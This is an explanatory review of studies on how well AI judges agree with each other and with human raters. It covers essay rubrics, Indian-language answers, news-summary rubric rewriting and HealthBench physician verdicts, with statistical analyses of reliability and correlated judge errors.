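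The judges disagreed no more on the six questions without criteria than on those with detailed criteria. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were on average 8% of full marks apart without criteria and about 9% apart with them. But the answers' average marks varied much less on the six questions, with a standard deviation of 4% of full marks, compared with 22% or more elsewhere. If the judges' error has a standard deviation of 4% in both cases, the formula gives a reliability of 0.97 when the answers' marks have a standard deviation of 22%, and 0.5 when they have one of 4%.

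The same thing may have happened in Song's experiment. Gemini's MERG scores for DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for Claude's and 6.9 for GPT's. A judge that gives nearly all high marks has little room to separate good answers from better ones, and that alone can make its scores correlate poorly with another judge's.

### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

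The questions without criteria were mostly free writing, so the type of question could explain the bunching. To test this, Lin took the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria and had the six judges grade the same answers again, first without the criteria and then without the official answers as well. The last column of the table gives the median spread of marks, as a percentage of the original spread, for the five questions that clearly separated the models' answers.

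| What the judges had | Intraclass correlation | Change in average mark | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6% of full marks | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4% of full marks | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no real difference to reliability, but removing the official answers reduced it sharply. Part of the cause was probably bunching again, which Lin warns about. If the spread of all the marks had shrunk to 68% and the judges' errors had stayed the same size, the coefficient would have dropped from 0.88 to about 0.77. This estimate is rough because the 68% comes from only five questions, but the further drop to 0.63 suggests that the judges also disagreed more. Their marks moved further from those they had given with the full rubric, and the cheaper model's marks moved further at low effort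 than at high effort, although reasoning effort had hardly affected grading before.

The results for individual questions help explain why. Marks kept their full spread on a mathematics question and one civics question, which the judges could answer for themselves. On questions where judges needed the official answer to check a response, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%. Without the official answer, a judge has to solve the problem before grading it, so agreement depends on the judges' ability.

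Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria alone left the judges with only the question. The finding that criteria are redundant once judges have the official answer therefore rests on at most nine questions.

Shared surface habits, such as a preference for length, do not seem to explain the agreement with the full rubric. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and earned almost the same average mark. Lin's explanation for the correlations is that answers covering more of the required points tend to be both longer and better.

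### Shared facts and shared formats

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they changed different things. Song and colleagues replaced a common rubric with three different ones, but never had the judges grade without a rubric. Lin removed text but never gave the judges competing standards. Most of Lin's questions also had an official answer, while a horror story has none.

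Judges who are given an official answer have a fact to check against, so they can agree without sharing any view of what makes an answer good. Song's dimension names give judges only a format. The name "style" ensures that they all assess style, but it doesn't tell them which style is better. Official answers and dimension names both raise agreement. Of the four explanations set out at the start, a checkable answer mostly explains Lin's result and shared instructions mostly explain the jump in Song's experiment, so neither is evidence that the judges share people's values.

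Giving an AI judge the official answer does not always help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that AI judges become unreliable when the answer they are given contradicts what they learned in training. A reference answer may also matter less for long texts than for exams. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that rubrics often improved how well judges ranked answers, while reference answers helped less consistently. But the judge that chose most accurately between two answers did have a reference, so the best form of guidance seems to depend on the task.

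The essays are the questions in Lin most like Song's writing tasks, and they revealed almost nothing. On each essay, the models' average marks differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether the judges had detailed criteria or none. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may have been unable to tell better prose from worse. Lin points out that only human markers could settle which.

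## Indian-language answers: AI consensus compared with human agreement

Studies by Lin and by Song and colleagues measured how well AI judges agree with each other, but had no human graders. To interpret that agreement, a developer also needs to know how well people agree with each other on the same answers, and how well the judges agree with the people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reports all three for answers in Indian languages.

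The main data come from an earlier project. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had native speakers write questions about health, finance and local culture, then collected answers from 30 language models. One question asks why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. Three native speakers rated each answer on three criteria:

- Linguistic acceptability (0 to 2) is how grammatical and natural the language is.
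- Task quality (0 to 2) is how fully and correctly the answer does what the question asked.
- Hallucinations (yes or no) records whether the answer contains made-up or false statements.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from five AI judges: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3. They used the 1,182 answers, in eight languages, that all three people had rated completely. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair.

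| Criterion | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person | Last figure as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the AI judges agreed with each other almost exactly as well as people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less. Each group had its own consensus, so the agreement within each group does not show that the judges could replace the people.

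The gap was smallest on task quality, the one criterion that Mukherjee and colleagues treat as having a verifiable answer. That fits Lin's exam results, where the judges could check against official answers. But it is only one criterion, and it isn't clearly separate from the subjective ones. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, though whether an answer contains a false statement seems at least as factual as whether it is complete. Watts's human raters also had to consider hallucinations when they scored task quality.

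The AI judges agreed more with each other than with people in all three subject areas and all eight languages. Across languages, the gap ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. Language models learn mostly from English text, so the gap could well be smaller for English answers.

### Why an average of raters flatters a judge

An earlier version of the analysis made the judges look better than people on task quality. It compared each judge with the average of the three raters, which gave a correlation of 0.519, and set this beside the 0.474 between two individual people. But an average is steadier than any one rater, so anything that correlates with the raters correlates better with their average. If raters correlate with each other at ρ, the usual formula is:

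correlation with the average of k raters = correlation with one rater × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For task quality, this gives 0.418 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.474)) = 0.519. Averaging the human scores therefore accounts for the whole apparent improvement.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers took each of the three raters in turn and compared both that person and each judge with the average of the other two raters. On task quality, the correlation with that average was about 0.55 for the person and 0.49 for a judge.

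The same problem affects a more favorable result from Watts and colleagues. When GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, its kappa with the people's combined verdict was 0.49, nearly as high as the 0.54 among the people themselves. Combining three people's verdicts raises GPT-4's kappa but not the human one, so the real gap is probably wider.

### Correlation as an angle

The "geometry" in the paper's title refers to picturing correlation as an angle. Suppose a judge scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, and a person scores them 2, 0 and 1. Both average 1, so subtracting the average leaves (+1, 0, −1) for the judge and (+1, −1, 0) for the person. Each list defines an arrow in space, with one coordinate per answer. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Here it is 0.5, so the angle is 60°. A perfect correlation would give 0°, and no correlation would give 90°.

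An arrow's length shows how widely a grader's scores are spread. Its direction shows which answers the grader scores above others, and by how much relative to that spread. A judge that gives nearly every answer a similar score has a short arrow. Stretching the arrow would spread the judge's scores over more of the scale, but would not bring the arrow's direction any closer to a person's.

For a single criterion, the angle contains the same information as the correlation. On linguistic acceptability, two people's scores are about 69° apart, and a judge's and a person's are about 78° apart. The paper also reports angles of 84° to 89° between judges and people, which come from combining several criteria and taking the direction in which the two sets of scores match least. People are 74° to 78° apart from each other on that measure, so a large angle is not by itself a sign of failure.

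### Why more judges do not cancel a shared error

As with the rankings in Song's experiment, averaging reduces the judges' random errors but not the errors they share. If the judges all differ from the human raters in the same direction, their average will too.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by averaging every possible combination of their five judges. The table shows their angles converted back into correlations with the average of two people. The last column is estimated from the formula above, assuming that additional people would agree as well as the original three did.

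| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person | Five people averaged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Averaging the judges clearly helped. On task quality, two judges together did better than one person. On the other two criteria, all five together fell short of one person, and far short of what five people would probably achieve. Linguistic acceptability is the most informative case because consensus was almost equally strong among the judges and among the people. Averaging therefore removes about as much individual error from one group as from the other, and the remaining disagreement is mostly a difference between the two groups.

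The researchers go further and claim that no panel of such judges, however large, would match one person on the two subjective criteria. That depends on how they extended the trend. They assumed that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, which probably makes the gains run out too early. By the formula for averages, the limit for a very large panel is:

correlation of one judge with people / √(correlation between judges)

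This gives a limit of about 0.42 for linguistic acceptability (0.25 / √0.356) and 0.49 for hallucinations. A huge panel might therefore do about as well as one person, or slightly better, but it would not match a few people. Rewriting a rubric to raise consensus among AI judges is also risky, because the limit falls if the judges agree more with each other but no better with people.

Giving some judges more weight than others does not solve the problem either. The best weighted combination of the five explained 45% of the variation in people's average scores on task quality, but only about 20% on each of the subjective criteria. Some of the rest is noise in the human ratings, which no judge could predict. Based on the agreement among the three raters, even perfect knowledge of the group's opinion would explain only about 73% of the variation on task quality and a little over 60% on the other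 criteria. The weighted panel explained roughly three-fifths of the predictable variation on task quality and a third on the subjective criteria.

Other researchers have found the same problem by counting errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. If the judges' errors correlate at ρ on average, a panel of n judges carries as much independent information as this many judges whose errors are unrelated:

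effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or 2.6. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they differed from the human majority on about one item in eleven.

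Newer models make fewer errors but share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

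Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Adding judges with more independent errors is useful only if they are also accurate enough. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

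### Different values, instructions or abilities

These figures don't explain why the judges lean the same way. Different values are one possibility, but part of the gap in the Indian-language data could come from instructions. The people all worked from the same few short lines, and most pairs of judges shared a differently worded prompt, but a judge and a person shared only the names of the criteria and the scales. Song's experiment suggests that most of the agreement from a shared rubric comes from those names, so the effect of the different wording may be small. Giving the judges the human raters' exact guidelines would have tested this.

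An AI judge might also disagree with human raters because it can't spot errors, even if it values grammar and truth as much as they do. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages and more easily misled by a confident false statement. When people had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 still chose a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. The human raters also searched online to check facts, which the later judges were instructed not to do.

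In a second dataset, from *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), people and AI judges had more similar instructions. Indian data workers wrote health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and native speakers graded the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues had 14 AI judges score the same answers. Both groups were asked the same four questions about each answer's clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, though the people also had examples of what each rating meant. On average, the judges' scores correlated at only 0.09 with people's and 0.18 with each other's, so sharing the questions was not enough to produce agreement.

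The graders also compared pairs of answers. Hamna and colleagues gave them no criteria for this and told them to choose by personal preference, so their choices are close to unaided preference, although some may have had the four questions in mind. The AI judges, who did have a list of criteria, had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The data do not identify individual raters, so they cannot be used to measure how well two people agree, and without that figure it is hard to say how bad 0.128 is.

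In one health question, the AI judges may have missed what mattered to people. A Kannada speaker asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money for every service. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, AI judges favored detailed instructions for filing a complaint. People wanted an answer that recognized the fear of retaliation and the patient's dependence on the same centre, and suggested safer routes such as a community health worker or a joint complaint. The example seems to show a difference in values, but it is one of four similar cases that the researchers picked by hand and present only as illustrations.

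*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on other tasks, judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists literal reading of the rubric, unwritten conventions, shared training and reluctance to give top marks as possible causes, but its data could not separate them either.

### What training on human labels changed

If AI judges rate answers differently from people, training them on human ratings might bring their ratings closer to people's. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on the health data with three open models, Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse. They trained each model on 5,683 human ratings, then trained some versions further on 2,935 human choices between answers.

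| Average of the three models | Spread of scores, relative to people's | Angle to people's scores | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | 87.8° | 0.081 |
| Trained on ratings | 1.07 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| Trained on ratings, then choices | 1.08 | 87.1° | 0.132 |

Before training, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of human scores. After training, they were spread as widely as people's, but their direction hardly changed. When the researchers split each model's change in scores into parts, movement toward the human direction made up at most 3.5% of it. For Sarvam-M and Gemma, between 17% and 30% of the change only stretched the model's original scores, and most of the rest was unrelated to either the original scores or the human scores.

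The angle understates the improvement, since the correlation rose by more than half. But the correlation started very low, and the researchers kept the best version of each model at every stage, which favors the trained models because there were more versions to choose from. Training also made some scores worse, with agreement on completeness falling from 0.134 to 0.079.

Adding examples to the prompt raised the correlation with human ratings at least as much as training did. With up to three answers that people had already rated, the untrained Sarvam-M rose from 0.106 to 0.184, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.123. A trained version with three examples also reached 0.184 and improved on all four criteria, whereas examples alone left completeness unchanged. As in the essay experiments, examples seem to convey how people apply criteria better than the criteria themselves do. The researchers note that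 0.184 is still far below the correlation of 0.474 between people, but the 0.474 comes from different answers and from the criterion on which people agreed most, so the highest correlation a judge could reach on these health answers is unknown.

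## News summaries: clarifying a rubric until AI judges agree

When AI judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and a developer could rewrite the unclear parts until the judges agree. This needs no human graders, but as the previous section noted, the judges may end up agreeing more with each other without agreeing more with people.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this on answers that people had already graded, so they could measure both kinds of agreement. Their clearest results come from news summaries in *SummEval*, the collection behind Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts rate each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

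- Coherence is how well the sentences build into an organized whole.
- Consistency is whether the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting.
- Relevance is whether the summary includes only important information.

### Finding and rewriting the disputed clauses

The experts' guidelines served as the original rubric. Han and Kim revised it as follows:

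1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the guidelines for each quality into separate clauses, 14 in all.
2. Five AI judges graded summaries of five articles. For each clause, they recorded a pass, a fail or "not applicable", with a short reason.
3. The researchers calculated how often each of the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts on a clause. They selected the most disputed clauses, up to half of those for each quality.
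4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the summaries that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the researchers added examples, pairing a summary that all five judges had passed with one that all five had failed.
5. The judges scored summaries of 20 other articles under the new rubric.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Human ratings were not used to choose or rewrite the clauses.

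Any rewriting might raise agreement, especially if it adds examples, as it sometimes did in the essay experiments. Han and Kim therefore made a control rubric by having the same editor, under the same instructions, rewrite an equal number of clauses that had not been selected. They drew these clauses at random but had few to choose from. For coherence and relevance, they had to use both remaining clauses. The control thus shows the effect of rewriting the less disputed part of the rubric.

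### More agreement among judges, but not with experts

The table gives the results for several versions of the rubric. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Kendall's tau measures how well the judges' average score agrees with the experts' average score.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Guidelines as a list of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
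| List with disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List with other clauses rewritten (control) | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Whole rubric rewritten without information about disputes | 0.570 | 0.501 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original guidelines (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the control (0.047 to 0.097). The judges' disagreements therefore showed where new wording would make a difference.

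Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.021. Even an increase of 0.021 would mean that only about one more pair of summaries in a hundred matched the experts' order. The control agreed with the experts slightly more than the rubric with the disputed clauses rewritten. The difference was 0.022, with an interval that just reaches zero. The control also had more examples, because judges are more likely to agree unanimously on clauses they rarely dispute. Across the study's three datasets, 16 of the 23 control clauses had examples, compared with 12 of the 23 disputed ones. The extra examples may account for some of the difference.

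The editor and three of the five judges are Claude models, so the editor might have favored wording that those three judges read alike. But agreement rose more among the three small judges from different companies (weighted kappa from 0.578 to 0.654) than among the three Claude judges (0.707 to 0.757). Claude Haiku is in both groups, so the comparison is imperfect. When the judges repeated their gradings, the new wording made GPT-6 Luna and Gemini more consistent with themselves but made Opus and Sonnet less consistent, so greater self-consistency doesn't fully explain the gain.

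### What the experiment could have detected

Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, and they warn against reading the absence of a detectable change as proof of no change. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the new wording removed some of the judges' individual error, much of which averaging already cancels, and left their shared opinion as it was. If alpha stands in for the correlation between two judges, the reliability of their average is:

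reliability = 5 × alpha / (1 + 4 × alpha)

This rises from 0.87 to 0.90. Agreement with the experts should grow in proportion to the square root of this figure, from 0.501 to about 0.509. The experiment could not have detected a gain of 0.008, so the extra consensus may have slightly improved agreement with the experts. But the result is evidence against the new wording having brought the judges' shared reading much closer to the experts'.

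The rubric's format also complicates the comparison. Turning the guidelines into a list of clauses lowered agreement with experts from 0.501 to 0.480, though this drop could be chance. Both rewritten rubrics produced higher agreement than the list, by 0.014 for the disputed clauses and 0.036 for the control. The rewriting may have raised agreement slightly, and the list format may have lowered it.

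### Medical answers and dialogue

Han and Kim decided in advance that a rise in alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Neither of their other two datasets showed a rise that met that standard.

| Change from the original rubric | Among judges | With people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
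| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The measures of agreement with people differ between rows, so their sizes can't be compared. The fall for medical answers was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. They rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria there, affecting 15% of the gradings, so even a large effect on those criteria would have been hard to detect.

Agreement with people was also lower than under the control on both of these datasets, by 0.007 for medical answers and 0.012 for dialogue. All three differences are in the same direction, but each interval includes zero. They are a reason to be suspicious of consensus as a target, but only weak evidence that pursuing it does harm.

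The dialogue rubric may have left less to clarify. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, had six dialogue researchers try out the instructions, discuss their disagreements and revise the text before the main grading. The instructions gave "interesting" a clear but "somewhat rigid" definition, so that a rater's liking for football would not affect the score. The raters still weighted the separate qualities differently when they judged a response overall.

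Some disagreements come from mistakes rather than taste. In a trial before the main experiment, Han and Kim used a criterion that forbade asking the user follow-up questions. Two judges passed an invented answer that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku correctly explained that the answer broke the rule, then recorded the criterion as met. Clearer wording could fix that mistake, but looking for disagreements might not reveal it, because judges can make the same mistake.

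### Whose reading the new wording fixes

A disputed clause usually has several reasonable readings. Suppose one judge thinks "only important information" rules out every minor detail, while another thinks it rules out only repetition. The editor can raise consensus by choosing either reading, but only one may match what the experts had in mind, and the editor has no evidence about which. Han and Kim give this as the likely reason consensus rose without bringing the judges closer to the experts.

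The added examples could not supply that evidence, because they recorded the judges' own unanimous verdicts, not people's marks as in the essay experiments.

Part of the experts' shared reading of the guidelines was also unwritten. Their agreement rose sharply in the second round, when Fabbri and colleagues also let them discuss contested cases. Whatever they settled there was not added to the guidelines, so a model that edits the guidelines cannot recover it.

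The experts also never saw the rewritten clauses, because they had rated the summaries years earlier under the original guidelines. If they had rated them again under the new rubric, they might well have agreed more with the AI judges, as people agreed more with one another when Röttger and colleagues gave them detailed guidelines for hate speech. That increase would also have been an effect of shared instructions. The experiment isolates what instructions can do among AI judges alone, which is to raise their agreement with one another without detectably moving them toward people who have not read the instructions.

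The experts' ratings don't measure unaided preference either, because human raters often reach agreement by clarifying their instructions, as the AI judges did. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), the raters' alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds, and the researchers credit fuller guidelines for the improvement on relevance. An AI judge could therefore agree more with such raters without agreeing more with ordinary readers.

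### Repairs that use other evidence

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses in the rubric, then using a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. They tested only rewriting without human evidence, and rewriting with it might work better.

*PReMISE* selects criteria instead of rewriting them. It starts with pairs of answers for which people's preferences are known, and keeps only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. On new pairs, this raised the share of human choices that AI judges predicted correctly from 65.0% to 68.6%. The study also compared rubrics from several other methods, and the rubric that produced the most agreement among judges was not the one that best predicted people's choices.

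Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a result in *CalibratedRubric* that seems to contradict Han and Kim. They discarded the clauses that judges disputed instead of rewriting them, and used no human labels to choose which to drop. On legal tasks, the judges' kappa with human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743, but the second figure covers only the clauses that remained. Kappa could have risen because the disputed clauses were gone, even if the judges were no better at applying any clause. The discarded clauses might also have mattered to people.

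How much the judges agreed with each other on a clause was also only weakly correlated with how much they agreed with people (0.127). The judges passed 56% to 63% of items, while people passed 47%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not fully remove this difference.

Something other than consensus can also guide the revision. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) favored criteria that a stronger model's answers met more often than a weaker model's. Their rubrics matched expert-written rubrics' rankings of answers more closely than rubrics from rival methods did.

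### Stable judges and a minimum test

The panel in Han and Kim's experiment became more reliable, but the experiment didn't show that it became more valid. A single judge can also be reliable without being valid. The study by Norman and colleagues, introduced earlier, covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 AI judges on three collections of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, was both consistent and biased. Its test–retest reliability was 0.988, but the share of wins it gave to the first answer was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

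On MT-Bench, percentage agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, partly because of how the two measures treat ties. The average gap was only about 10 points on RewardBench, where each judge had to pick the better of two answers. Norman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the mix of labels. A simpler explanation is that the judges made fewer mistakes. With two equally common labels, the gap between percentage agreement and kappa equals the error rate, so a judge that is right 92% of the time has a kappa of 0.84 and a gap of 8 points.

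The judges' rankings also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. Eleven judges moved by at least four places between collections. Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference could change a judge's rank.

Norman and colleagues turn these findings into a minimum protocol for anyone who plans to use an AI judge:

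1. Report kappa or alpha as the main measure of agreement, alongside any percentage.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report how far the judge favors one position.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times, with the model's randomness set to zero and stored responses turned off.
4. Test the judge on at least two collections, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

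The second, third and fifth steps need no human labels, and they would expose a judge that is consistent only because it favors one position. They would not detect a panel that agrees on a reading of the rubric that people do not share. The first and fourth steps could detect this because they compare the judge with reference labels. But the protocol includes no check of what the human raters read before grading, so a judge could pass all five steps because it and the raters followed the same rubric.

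## Medical answers: do physicians and AI judges apply the criteria?

Shared instructions can explain why people and an AI judge agree only if both follow them. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, offers a way to check this because physicians and AI judges have marked the same replies against the same criteria.

### How HealthBench grades a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from the user. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Every criterion carries up to 10 points, or as many as −10 for errors and unsafe advice. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the scoring then works as follows:

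1. The model under test replies to the user's last message.
2. An AI judge reads the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and marks the criterion "met" or "not met". It does this separately for every criterion.
3. The points for all the criteria marked "met" are added up and divided by the highest total a reply could earn.

A rubric for chest pain might give 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for advising against driving, and −8 for suggesting a home remedy first. The judge decides only whether the reply meets each criterion, not how good it is as a whole. A reply that suggests a home remedy first, then tells the user to call an ambulance, but doesn't advise against driving, scores (9 − 8) / 14 = 0.07.

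### The judge compared with physicians

OpenAI also asked physicians to mark criteria as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each of which is one criterion applied to one reply. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

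OpenAI's measure of agreement, macro F1, is the average of two scores, one for each verdict, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate:

F1 for "met" = 2 × cases where both say "met" / (2 × cases where both say "met" + cases where they differ)

The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. A judge that marked 77% of criteria "met" at random would have a macro F1 of 0.50. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench judge, scored 0.709. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models, the newer judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698, while a physician scored 0.672 when compared with the other physicians on the same case. These AI judges therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

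That is a low bar, however. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of verdicts, but they would have agreed on about 65% by chance (0.77² + 0.23²), so their kappa is only about 0.36. The crowd workers who had detailed guidelines for hate speech reached 0.78. Specific criteria do not seem to have made physicians agree much more than they would have without them. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians who chose between whole answers to medical questions had a kappa of 0.47, though the answers and physicians were different.

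The comparison also covers only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, as did 85% of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI-written answers to health questions. A judge can behave differently on the two kinds. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma scored one model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the recurring criteria but 6.9 points higher on the full set. The two judges scored separate sets of replies from that model, but the researchers give good reasons to attribute the gap to the judges. Two judges that match physicians equally well can therefore give quite different scores.

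Hisada and colleagues tested AI judges on criteria written for individual conversations. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, had two physicians mark a reply to each, and settled the physicians' disagreements in a further review. Nine versions of AI judges had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

The settled verdicts make the judges look better than they are, as the averaged ratings did for Indian-language answers. The two physicians agreed on about 76% of verdicts. If the review kept those and sided with one physician or the other on the rest, the average physician matched the settled verdicts about 88% of the time (76% plus half of 24%), slightly more often than the best judge, at about 85%. The physicians' figure is inflated, though, because their own verdicts helped form the standard.

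### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

All these comparisons test whether a reply meets a criterion, not whether the criteria together describe a good reply. A physician who considers a criterion trivial must still mark it as met if the reply meets it, and one who notices a dangerous error that no criterion covers has nowhere to record it.

Most of the criteria seem medically sound. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, examines HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' own conversations with AI. With an AI model's help, the researchers found that medical guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria and contradicted only 28. But when Hisada and colleagues had physicians review HealthBench's own rubrics, they found some serious mistakes. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded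 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. If a physician and an AI judge both applied such criteria faithfully, they would agree on the wrong score.

Omissions from the criteria are a bigger problem. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied replies to 500 HealthBench questions and had a language model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose, into each copy. The model did not see the criteria. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. An AI judge then scored the original and altered replies under the HealthBench rubric.

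The original and altered replies most often tied. Counting a tie as half a win, the original beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It won a majority of comparisons for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that they mattered. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error changed, but nobody can list every mistake in advance. The errors were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can mark each criterion reasonably and miss something that physicians consider important.

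Clinicians and AI judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked AI judges whether medical answers were incomplete, mostly using general rubrics. When judge and clinician both found an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was a missing list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. Comparing only the verdicts would count this case as agreement. For part of the data, though, the "clinician" verdict came from GPT-4.1 applying clinicians' criteria.

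### What explains the physicians' disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians' verdicts vary. They fitted a statistical model in which each verdict depends on the physician, the criterion, and unexplained variation.

| Source | Share of variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
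| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The 2.4% shows that few physicians were generally harsh or lenient. Leaving out the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 15.8% doesn't measure disagreement, because physicians who agreed perfectly would still say "met" more often for an easy criterion than for a hard one. When Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. A few badly worded criteria are therefore not the main cause of disagreement. This fits Han and Kim's finding that rewriting disputed criteria in HealthBench did not raise agreement among AI judges.

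The remainder is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as disagreement over particular cases, but their model has no term for the reply, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that both physicians recognized. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians differ, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between physicians accounts for roughly 60% of it. By this rough calculation, at least 20 of the remainder's 82 percentage points must come from differences between replies.

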